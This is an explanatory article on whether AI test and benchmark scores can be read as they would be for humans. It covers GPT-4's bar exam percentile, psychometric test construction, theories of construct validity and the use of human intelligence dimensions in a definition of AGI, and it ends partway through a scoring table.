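# Measurement validity in AI testing: what test scores mean for systems that reason differently from humans

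## How human tests and AI benchmarks are built and scored

Measurement validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score, though psychologists disagree about the exact definition. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, including exams such as the SAT (the American college admission test) and intelligence tests. AI developers now give many of the same exams to language models, which are programs that generate text. They also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A model's exam score may not support the same conclusions as an identical score from a person, because the exams' designers relied on facts about how people learn, answer questions and differ from one another.

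### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known example dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and it does not show what current systems can do in law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's results on about thirty exams written for people, including the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many American states share. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at roughly the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, near the 10th.

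Half the points on the bar exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and two colleagues from the legal software company Casetext ran GPT-4's simulated exam. They took the percentile from a chart for a recent sitting, according to a footnote in their paper. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for such a chart. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so every chart is unofficial, and the most prominent ones come from Illinois. The chart that fits OpenAI's figure covers the February 2019 sitting, where a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Of the 710 February candidates in Illinois in 2021, 426 were repeaters.

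Martínez also compared the same 298-point score with the scores of other groups. He used another Illinois chart for July candidates. No chart existed for first-time candidates, so he assumed that their scores follow a normal curve, took the mean (287.6) from published figures, and calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate with the formula σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the standard normal value below which the failing share of candidates falls. He then excluded everyone who scored under 270, the most common pass mark, to approximate practising lawyers.

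| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | ~90th percentile | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

Martínez also lists the 48th percentile for the whole exam in the last row, apparently because his chart gives that value for a score of 300. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The last two rows rest on an assumed curve, so they are not precise to a single point. The direction of the correction is better supported, because in Illinois in 2023, 43% of February candidates passed, compared with 68% in July.

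The score of 298 is also uncertain because of how the written half was graded. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against 75.7% in the original. For the written half, Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland. They reported no official rubric and no training in bar grading, and at first they knew whose answers they were grading. Grading errors would have to be very large to turn the pass into a fail, since 298 is 28 points above the usual passing mark, but much smaller errors could change the percentile.

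When a law graduate scores 298, a licensing board concludes that she is fit to practise. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, accept that inference because they think that, in people, the understanding the exam demands carries over to the job, but they offer no data for this. Martínez is more doubtful even about people, because the exam covers general law instead of the law of any one state, and because lawyers' daily work does not consist of multiple-choice questions. Still, the graduate's score supports inferences about her other abilities, since someone who can write eight legal answers in six hours can almost certainly also read a letter, remember yesterday's meeting and notice that a client is upset.

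GPT-4 cannot be assumed to have that background. Its score of 298 supports the claim that, given certain prompts, it produced answers good enough to pass. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, the Illinois Institute of Technology, went further and called the result proof that an AI program can do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. GPT-4's other results in the same OpenAI table are a reason for caution. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature and below the 5th in competitive programming, an odd profile for a strong law graduate. Martínez also objects that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open, because its training text included so much law. The comparison is loose, since a model cannot look things up in its training text, but a test of what a graduate has learned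 and retained becomes a different test for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

### How test-makers build a test for people

The inference about the graduate depends on work done before anyone takes the exam. Test-makers begin with a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly. They write items, which are single questions or tasks that should reveal the construct. Then they try the items on a sample from the population that will take the test, discard the ones that work poorly, and repeat. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this cycle for a personality test for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and stress that the finished test fits only that population. Nobody would take young children's SAT scores at face value, for example.

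College Board, which runs the SAT, decided what to test partly by surveying a nationally representative sample of 1,645 college teachers. Its *Test Development* describes the next steps. Writers draft questions to a specification, and reviewers check each one for accuracy, fairness and style. Students then try out the questions, and analysts study the results before test-makers assemble a draft form. According to College Board's *Research and Test Development*, the trials are large and use representative samples of SAT takers.

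Test-makers rely heavily on two numbers when they analyse a trial. An item's difficulty is the share of the sample that answers it correctly. Its discrimination is how strongly success on it correlates with success on the rest of the test. If 70% of the best students and 68% of the weakest get an item right, it barely separates strong students from weak ones, and a test-maker will normally drop it. An item that everyone fails also can't distinguish between students.

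A norm is the distribution of scores in a stated reference group. It converts a raw count of right answers into a person's standing relative to that group. On an IQ test, if the reference group averages μ raw points with a standard deviation of σ, a person with x points has an IQ of 100 + 15(x − μ)/σ. An IQ of 130 therefore means only that the person scored two standard deviations above that group's average. This is why the choice between February and July candidates as the reference group mattered so much for GPT-4, which belonged to neither.

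Finally, test-makers collect evidence that the scores support the intended interpretation. College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) is more than 200 pages long and includes chapters on fairness and validity. It covers how SAT scores relate to later college results, as well as "cognitive labs", in which researchers study the response process, the steps students take to reach an answer. College Board is documenting its own product, but because the manual is published, outsiders can check the work.

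### How a language model takes a test

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a document and then tuned it with human feedback on its answers. A tester gives such a model an exam question in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The testing software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software draw less likely tokens more often, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Katz and colleagues therefore ran the multiple-choice section 18 times, across three temperatures and two prompts. Martínez ran it 50 times.

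Testers have considerable freedom in what they put in the prompt. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI showed GPT-4 five solved examples before each question and asked for the letter of the right answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI used chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out its working before it answers. Each written step matters because it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Developers have since trained models to write out their working at length without a special prompt.

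The software that manages all of this is called the harness. It assembles the prompt, calls the model, decides how much of the earlier text to keep, provides tools such as a web browser where the test allows them, and extracts the final answer from the output. These choices can change a score noticeably. Martínez measured 70.9% on the bar exam's multiple-choice section with a bare prompt and 79.5% with an elaborate one. For tasks such as repairing software, which take many steps and require the model to recover from its own errors, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats the model and its harness together as the test-taker. A law graduate taking the bar exam has nothing comparable to a harness. She also answers all 200 questions in a row over six hours, whereas a model usually gets each question in a fresh prompt, with no fatigue and no memory of the previous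 one.

### From answers to a benchmark score

Stanford AIMS Lab describes the outcome of any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. The entry Yᵢⱼ is 1 if system i gets item j right and 0 if it does not. Some benchmarks allow partial credit, or run an item several times and enter the share of successful attempts. Accuracy is then the average of a row:

accuracy of system i = (Yᵢ₁ + Yᵢ₂ + … + Yᵢₘ) / M, where M is the number of items.

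GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Interpreting such a score requires knowing the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that an earlier model scored well above that level on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions but about 17% behind human candidates.

A plain average over all questions gives more weight to subjects with more questions, which benchmark designers may not have intended. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model answers 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions correctly, and another answers 50% of the law questions and 90% of the chemistry questions correctly. Over these 2,066 questions, the first scores 84% and the second 56%, though both would score 70% if the subjects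 counted equally. This weighting is harmless if the score is read only as the share of these questions answered correctly. It is a problem if the score is read as general ability, since nobody has argued that law is almost six times as good an indicator of ability as chemistry.

### Steps that benchmark authors usually skip

Set against the making of the SAT, the usual benchmark lacks several things:

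- **A stated construct.** In a review of more than 400 benchmarks from leading conferences, about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they meant to measure, as Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, report.
- **A trial on a sample from a stated population,** and with it the analysis that removes items which fail to separate strong test-takers from weak ones.
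- **Norms.** An accuracy of 86.4% does not place a model in any distribution. Some authors add a human baseline, the scores of a defined sample of people on the same items.
- **Statements of uncertainty.** Bean and colleagues found surprisingly few benchmarks that use statistics to draw their conclusions.
- **Evidence about the response process and about outcomes outside the test,** of the kind that College Board gathers with its cognitive labs and its studies of college results.

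Bean and colleagues are not neutral, because they led the review they describe and want evaluators to adopt their recommendations. Their count is still consistent with the view of Sühr and colleagues, who know of shared standards for administering benchmarks but of no widely adopted framework for developing and validating them.

Some benchmark authors do try out their items, but with a different aim. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, tested every candidate question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. Early scores were therefore very low (2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o), and Riemer and Peter note that this was intended. A psychometrician would find this filter odd, because it keeps the items that a few models failed at one time without showing whether those items would separate better systems from worse ones. Models have since scored far higher.

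Part of the neglect is understandable, because a trial sample has to come from a population, and nobody has settled what the population of language models is. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many are adapted from a few original models, so they are a poor substitute for 4,500 separate test-takers.

### From "dataset" to "intelligence"

Early benchmarks came with modest claims. MNIST (1998), a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet (2009), a collection of labelled photographs, were introduced as datasets or databases and used to check how often a program gave the right label. In 2018, GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was still described as a way to evaluate performance on existing tasks. Sühr and colleagues trace the change in wording from there. The MMLU paper (2020) set out to measure the knowledge a model picks up in training, which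 was a bigger claim but still one about knowledge. By 2024, the paper on its successor, MMLU-Pro, listed MMLU among benchmarks that measure "general intelligence", along with a set of school science questions and a selection of hard tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. None of the three had been introduced that way. In 2025, the paper on a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard described the original as a test of general reasoning, which the original paper had not claimed.

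These quotations were hand-picked for a position paper, so they do not show how common the habit is. Bean and colleagues describe the same shift, though, from recognising digits to abstract and often vague targets such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness", and they add that the evaluators' job has become much harder. A wrong label on a handwritten 7 is easy to spot, but it is harder to judge whether a question calls for reasoning, because that depends partly on who is answering it and how.

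Sühr and colleagues would keep leaderboards. They accept that a fixed set of questions can rank models usefully and push engineers to improve them, and that the rankings often hold up when researchers rebuild the test set, even where the accuracy figures change.

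## What it means for a measurement to be valid

A leaderboard can rank models usefully before anyone has settled what its scores mean. Validity becomes an issue when someone treats a score as evidence of something beyond the answers themselves, such as skill at mathematics. Psychologists have disagreed since at least the 1950s about what justifies that inference.

Suppose two language models each correctly solve 95 of the 100 equations on an algebra test. The answers had leaked onto the web, and the first model, the "recall model", reproduces them from its training text. Its five errors are on questions missing from the leaked copy. The second, the "rotation model", had not encountered the questions before. It represents each number as a set of angles and does arithmetic by rotating them, which no person does. Like long division, this method gives the right answer for all the kinds of equation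 on the test, apart from occasional slips.

### What accuracy and reliability leave out

Both models have an accuracy of 95%, and nobody disputes the count. Reliability is the consistency of a score when a tester repeats the measurement. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of it, splits an observed score X into a stable part T and a random error E:

X = T + E, and reliability = Var(T) / Var(X), where Var is the variance across test-takers.

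T is the average score a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. Psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, call it the "true score", but the name is misleading because T need not reflect the construct at all. The recall model's T is about 95, the same as the rotation model's. Similarly, a tape measure can measure the circumference of a head accurately and reliably, but that doesn't make it a measure of intelligence.

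Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook on AI evaluation, has an example close to the recall model. A hypothetical coding benchmark produces rankings that barely move between runs and passes every check of internal consistency. But its questions come from a popular programming tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. The scores are reproducible, but they reflect memory for particular solutions. Adding questions that had also leaked would only give a more precise estimate of how much a model had memorised. The standard error of a 95% score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, with 100 questions and about 0.2 with 10,000.

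### A construct and the laws around it

The older way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester cares about, such as success in a job. This fails when no outcome is good enough to be the standard, as is usual with attributes like anxiety or reasoning. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate tests without such a criterion.

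"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955) argues that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a "nomological network". These laws can connect constructs to each other, constructs to things that anyone can observe, or observable things to each other. They can be statistical, and in psychology they are usually rough. A construct is scientifically acceptable only if at least some of its laws involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against it. To defend reading a score as a measure of the construct, a researcher derives predictions from the network and tests them.

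"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use X to predict sweating without deciding what X measures. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which both fit the anxiety explanation. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims. This counts against the ambition explanation, because ambition should be related to a student's career plans.

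A test can support some inferences and not others, so the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. As Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

For algebra, the network includes the laws that people with more of the ability solve equations they have not seen before, improve after lessons, and do better in physics courses that depend on algebra. The recall model breaks the first law when a tester changes the numbers in the equations. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a human version of this problem, in which coaching raises a pupil's test score. If the coaching also improves the pupil's thinking in school, the test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure.

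The rotation model obeys the first law but may break others. For example, students drop minus signs, take longer over longer equations, and can usually say what they did at each step. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations, which are that the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was faulty. An evaluator could therefore revise the network, for example by splitting algebra ability into the ability to find solutions and the ability to find them by the steps students use. The revised network would have to be tested on new data, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit existing results. A more basic difficulty is that the 1955 paper defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people. The network idea does not depend on that restriction, but every law in the algebra network comes from observing people, so an evaluator has to find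 out which of them apply to a machine.

Correlations can set limits on how much of the reliable variance in test scores reflects the trait being tested. If a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that needs creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers could rarely do much better than set such limits.

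Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed the advice to quantify construct validity through networks, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Some benchmark authors also skip validation.

Stanford AIMS Lab points out that two different theories of what a test measures can predict exactly the same correlations, in which case more data cannot show which is right. Suppose a test has two algebra questions and two geometry questions. One theory has two separate abilities that correlate at 0.5, with each question depending on its own ability with a loading (strength of dependence) of 0.8. The two algebra questions then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as do the two geometry questions, and an algebra question correlates with a geometry question at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. A rival theory has one general ability behind all four questions,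 plus an unrelated specific ability for each pair, and every loading is √0.32, about 0.57. Questions from different pairs share only the general ability, so they correlate at 0.32. Questions from the same pair share both abilities, so they correlate at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. Because the two theories predict the same correlations, the test results cannot show whether a general ability exists.

### Too little of the construct, or too much of something else

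The two standard names for threats to a score's validity come from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. In his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he says that both threats are present in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. The invented algebra test has only equations, with no inequalities, graphs or word problems. Both models' scores overstate what the evaluator knows about them by the same amount.

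Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for systematic reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower a score, as when a history test uses such difficult prose that weak readers fail questions whose answers they know. It can also raise one, as in Messick's examples of a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well and a sight-reading exam in which a musician gets a piece she has practised. The recall model is the extreme case because nearly all of its 95% score comes from irrelevant easiness.

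Evaluators cannot sort causes into relevant and irrelevant until they have defined the construct. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant to a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted and that includes communication. Similarly, if algebra ability means getting correct solutions, the rotation model's odd method is irrelevant. If the ability includes setting out steps that another person can follow, a test that marks only final answers underrepresents it, and the model's 95% is weak evidence about the missing part.

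### Interpretation, use and consequences

By the 1980s, textbooks commonly divided validity into three kinds: content (whether the questions cover the subject), criterion (whether scores predict an outcome) and construct (whether the test measures the trait it is meant to measure). Messick objected that testers treated the three as substitutes, so that evidence of one kind excused them from providing the others. His *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* (1988) called for a single concept that covers both the science and the ethics of testing, and he developed it at length the following year. His 1995 version defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score.

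Samuel Messick treated validity as a single concept with six aspects, which testers can use as a checklist. The first three concern whether the tasks cover the construct, whether test-takers actually use the processes that theory predicts, and whether the scoring matches the construct's structure. The other three concern whether scores hold across groups, settings and tasks, whether they relate to other measures as expected, and what happens when people use them.

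The last aspect is the disputed one. Messick held that harm counts against the validity of a test use only when it stems from one of the two threats. Suppose a school adopts the recall model to check homework because it scored 95%, and the model marks correct work as wrong. The harm comes from irrelevant easiness in the score, so it is evidence of invalidity. If the school instead adopts the rotation model, which checks homework well, and then dismisses its tutors, the score was sound and the dismissals are a question of social policy. A harder case arises if the school uses the rotation model as a tutor and its explanations baffle the pupils. That harm is evidence that the test left out something tutoring requires.

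Some specialists thought Messick made the concept of validity cover too much by including values and the consequences of test use. Messick replied that he had added nothing, since words like "intelligence" and "competence" already imply that more is better, and a tester who ignores those values still acts on them. His reply is more convincing about how scores are interpreted than about how they are used, because a test-maker can check what a label implies but can't foresee every way others will use a published benchmark.

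The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed a manageable way to validate test scores, described most fully in a 2013 article. Anyone who proposes to interpret or use a score first writes out the proposal as a chain of inferences, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument, and then tests each link, with more ambitious claims needing more support. A typical chain leads from the answers to a score, then to expected performance on similar questions, then to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision.

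For the claim "this model gave 95 correct answers to this test", only the first link matters, and both models pass. The recall model fails at the second link because it cannot solve similar questions. The rotation model passes the second link, so the evaluator next needs evidence about algebra outside the test, such as equations from an engineering problem. The decision to use the rotation model depends on the job, because the evidence that supports using it as a calculator does not support using it as a tutor.

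The method tests only the assumptions that someone thinks to include in the argument. In 1992 Kane analysed a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and listed seven assumptions for the test-maker to check. Messick noticed that none of them concerned the scoring. A total score lets strength in one algebra skill compensate for weakness in another, so if calculus requires every skill, a student may end up in the wrong course.

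### What causes the scores

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected most of this framework. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Their definition leaves out the network, the argument and the consequences. They concluded that validation research should study how the attribute produces the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

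The recall model's score does not meet this definition because it depends on which questions leaked, and a change in the model's ability at algebra, if it has any, would hardly affect it. AI developers can test what a score depends on more directly than psychologists can, because they control how a model is trained. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests doing this by changing the training data and training methods. For example, if a developer retrained both models without the leaked answers, the recall model's score would drop sharply and the rotation model's would stay the same.

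The rotation model is a harder case. Some mechanism in it causes its correct answers, and improving that mechanism would raise its score. Whether the mechanism is the same attribute that causes students' scores depends on what algebra ability is. If it is a set of mental operations that people learn at school, the rotation model does not have it, and the test measures something else in the model. If it is a capacity that different mechanisms can provide, the student and the model can both have it. An example from physics gives some support to the second view. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, though they measure the two in entirely different ways, because one theory of heat covers both. But no comparable theory covers algebra in people and in language models.

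In 1983, Susan Embretson distinguished the two kinds of research at issue in this dispute. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers. Researchers study it by breaking a task into steps and checking a model of those steps against the data. Nomothetic span is how strongly scores relate to other measures, such as school grades or other tests. Borsboom and colleagues emphasize construct representation, while the classic validation study of a selection test examines nomothetic span.

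Nomothetic span and construct representation can lead to different conclusions about a test. Suppose, for the recall model, that a leak affected many mathematics benchmarks and that models trained on more web text saw more of the answers. Scores on these benchmarks would then correlate strongly across models. An evaluator who looked only at nomothetic span would see that algebra scores correlate with the other scores and conclude that the algebra test measures mathematical ability. Only a study of how the models reach their answers would uncover the mistake. The rotation model's correlations with other tests are genuine, but an account of its processes based on how students solve the problems would be wrong.

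### The five kinds of evidence

Professional practice follows the side of the debate that emphasises evidence. Its main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It lists five sources of evidence, which test-makers combine into one case for that interpretation.

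| Source of evidence | Recall model | Rotation model |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Experts judge whether the questions cover algebra | The same judgement, since the questions are the same |
| Response processes | The model retrieves stored answers | The model follows a sound method that no student uses |
| Internal structure | Success depends on whether a question leaked, whatever its topic | Success may follow an order of difficulty unlike students' |
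| Relations to other variables | The score collapses on new equations | The score holds on new equations |
| Consequences of testing | Users get wrong answers to new problems | Users get right answers, perhaps with explanations they cannot follow |

Expert review of the questions, in the first row, is the evidence that benchmark authors are most likely to have, but it cannot distinguish the models. The evidence in the fourth row is the easiest way to expose the recall model, because it needs only a new set of equations. The evidence in the second row is the most informative but the hardest to get, since a model's written working may not show how it reached its answer.

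Two of the rows contrast the rotation model with students, but neither shows whether a score of 95% means the same for a model as for a student. Psychometricians have a separate condition for that, measurement invariance, which holds when test-takers with equal ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to.

The 2014 edition appears to be the current one. Its publishers made it free to read in March 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. In June 2024 they announced the members of a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The committee had not finished by April 2026. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a 10 April joint session on the foundations of the revised Standards, and AERA invited its members' views at another, on applications such as workplace and educational testing.

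### Where the definitions lead to different conclusions

Once the leak is known, the claim that the recall model can do algebra is invalid under every definition. Before then, the definitions give different results. If experts have approved the questions, and the scores are stable and correlate well with other benchmarks, then under the evidence-based definition the interpretation has considerable support and is to that extent valid. Messick accepts this and calls validity "an evolving property". Under the causal definition, the test never measured algebra ability in models that had seen the answers, regardless of what anyone knew.

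The causal definition fits the way people talk about other errors. A doctor may have good grounds for a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and nobody would say that the new test results changed the patient's illness. Defenders of the evidence-based definition can answer that a school has to decide today whether to buy the model, and can act only on what it knows. The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the causal condition to define validity and accumulated evidence to establish it. This is sensible, but it requires an evaluator to assume that the construct exists. If "reasoning" turns out to be a collection of unrelated skills, no test of it can be valid in the causal sense, even if its scores are useful.

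The role of consequences in validity remains in dispute after that compromise. Under the causal definition, a school that uses an excellent algebra test to choose a tutor has made a bad decision with a valid test. Under Messick's, the school's interpretation of the score as evidence of fitness to tutor is invalid. Both sides would advise the school against this use, but they disagree about who must check whether a test suits its use. Under Messick's broader definition, that check is part of validation, so the publisher of a benchmark cannot leave it all to the buyer.

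People within each camp disagree about whether the test is valid for the rotation model. The answer depends on which laws an evaluator includes in the network, which interpretation she argues for, or which attribute she believes causes the scores. In every case she first has to decide whether algebra ability includes the way a person does algebra, and she can't answer that from a definition of validity.

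### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn these ideas into a procedure for AI evaluation. They argue that the same benchmark result can support one claim and fail to support another. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also involves common sense and adaptability. Evaluators need more evidence the further their claims go beyond what they measured.

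The procedure first separates two kinds of claim. A claim may concern a criterion, which here means anything that an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on a given textbook's questions. Or it may concern a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then compares the object of the claim with the thing she measured:

- **The claim is about the thing she measured.** She needs to show that the questions cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). Both requirements apply to every other claim as well.
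- **The claim is about a different criterion.** She also needs evidence that the benchmark predicts it, or agrees with an accepted measure of it (criterion validity). If she can't obtain either, she has to argue through a construct, and needs evidence that the benchmark measures that construct.
- **The claim is about a construct.** The benchmark should have the internal structure that theory predicts, correlate with other measures of the same construct, and not correlate with measures of unrelated ones (construct validity). She also needs a nomological network.

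Their fifth form is consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the scores. The five forms resemble the five sources in the Standards, but response processes, for example, are not a separate form. Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues do not fold every form into construct validity. They follow Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that doing so undervalues practical usefulness. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores in linear algebra, people can use them for that purpose without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is.

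Their main worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry whose answers are hard to find with a search engine. They test three increasingly ambitious claims against the evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The claims are that AI systems can accurately answer specialised multiple-choice questions in these sciences, that they can answer specialised scientific questions in general, and that they have general reasoning abilities that go beyond human specialisation.

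The first claim is about the same thing the test measures, so criterion and construct validity raise no difficulty. Content validity has good support, since experts wrote the questions and experts score well above non-experts on them. But the questions may miss some topics or overweight certain subfields, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend systematically comparing them with an outline of each science. External validity is less secure. Multiple-choice questions resemble academic exams, but nobody knows whether the result would hold for other formats without comparing it with results on other science tests. The first claim is therefore reasonable if limited to questions like GPQA's.

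More ambitious claims need other kinds of evidence. To claim that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher score on a PhD qualifying exam, an evaluator would need both scores for the same systems. To support the claim about general reasoning, she would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and are distinct from measures of, say, memorisation. A model that knows a lot of science could score well without reasoning well in general. Salaudeen and colleagues rate the evidence for each claim as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and describe these ratings as subjective.

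The procedure has a weak spot, which the algebra models illustrate. The claim "This model answers algebra questions accurately" is false of the recall model, but an evaluator could miss this because the claim seems to describe exactly what she measured, leaving no doubt about construct validity. She will discover the error only if she tests external validity by writing new questions, which is essential when answers have leaked. The procedure works well for the rotation model. It supports the claim about accuracy on new equations, but doesn't support claims about human-like reasoning until someone supplies the evidence.

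How a claim is classified can have legal effects. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have heavier obligations. Risk is a construct, so a regulator who relies on a benchmark score to judge it is making the kind of claim that needs the most evidence. That evidence would include a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that none yet exists for AI constructs. The network they print as an illustration comes from human psychology and relates general intelligence to the subtests of a Wechsler intelligence scale, a widely used IQ test. They warn that it may not carry over to machines.

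## Human intelligence dimensions as a scale for AI

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have observed this pattern for more than a century and have used it to sort human abilities into dimensions. Intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales depend on the same pattern. Two groups of AI researchers have recently built scales from human abilities to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as people's.

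### Where the dimensions come from

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils' marks in different school subjects correlated with one another. He proposed that a single general ability, which psychologists now call the general factor or g, contributes to all of them. His method grew into factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few latent traits. In its simplest form, a person's standardised score on test i is

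Xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is her level of general ability, the loading λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If two tests have nothing in common except g, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for matrix puzzles, 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for arithmetic. The puzzles then correlate at 0.56 with vocabulary and 0.48 with arithmetic, and vocabulary correlates at 0.42 with arithmetic. An analyst can recover the loadings from these three correlations alone. For example, (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the puzzles' loading.

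Real scores rarely fit a single factor. Suppose the analyst adds a test of general information, which also has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. That factor alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 with vocabulary, but she finds 0.70. The excess suggests a second factor that only the two verbal tests share. Decades of such analyses led psychologists to place a layer of broad abilities between the general factor and the individual tests.

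The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines two versions of this layer. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, and his student John Horn added further abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and in 1993 published a hierarchy with three levels: many narrow abilities such as memory span, a handful of broad ones such as fluid reasoning, and g at the top. Researchers still disagree about the status of g. Horn rejected it, and in 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of mental processes rather than a single shared ability.

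Factor analysis can find only abilities that testers thought to include and on which the people in the sample differ. Both limits matter when researchers apply its results to AI. If every adult in a study could remember the start of a conversation by the end of it, a test of that ability would have no variance and would correlate with nothing, so the ability would not appear among the factors, however much people depend on it.

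### *A Definition of AGI*: ten components, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The paper turns the broad abilities of CHC theory, which co-author Kevin McGrew did much to develop, into ten components worth 10 points each, so a total of 100% would mean AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Stronger models have come out since.

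| Component | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks on school-leaving exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count letters, answer questions on a manual, find typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | Solve word problems, competition algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve logic puzzles, find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
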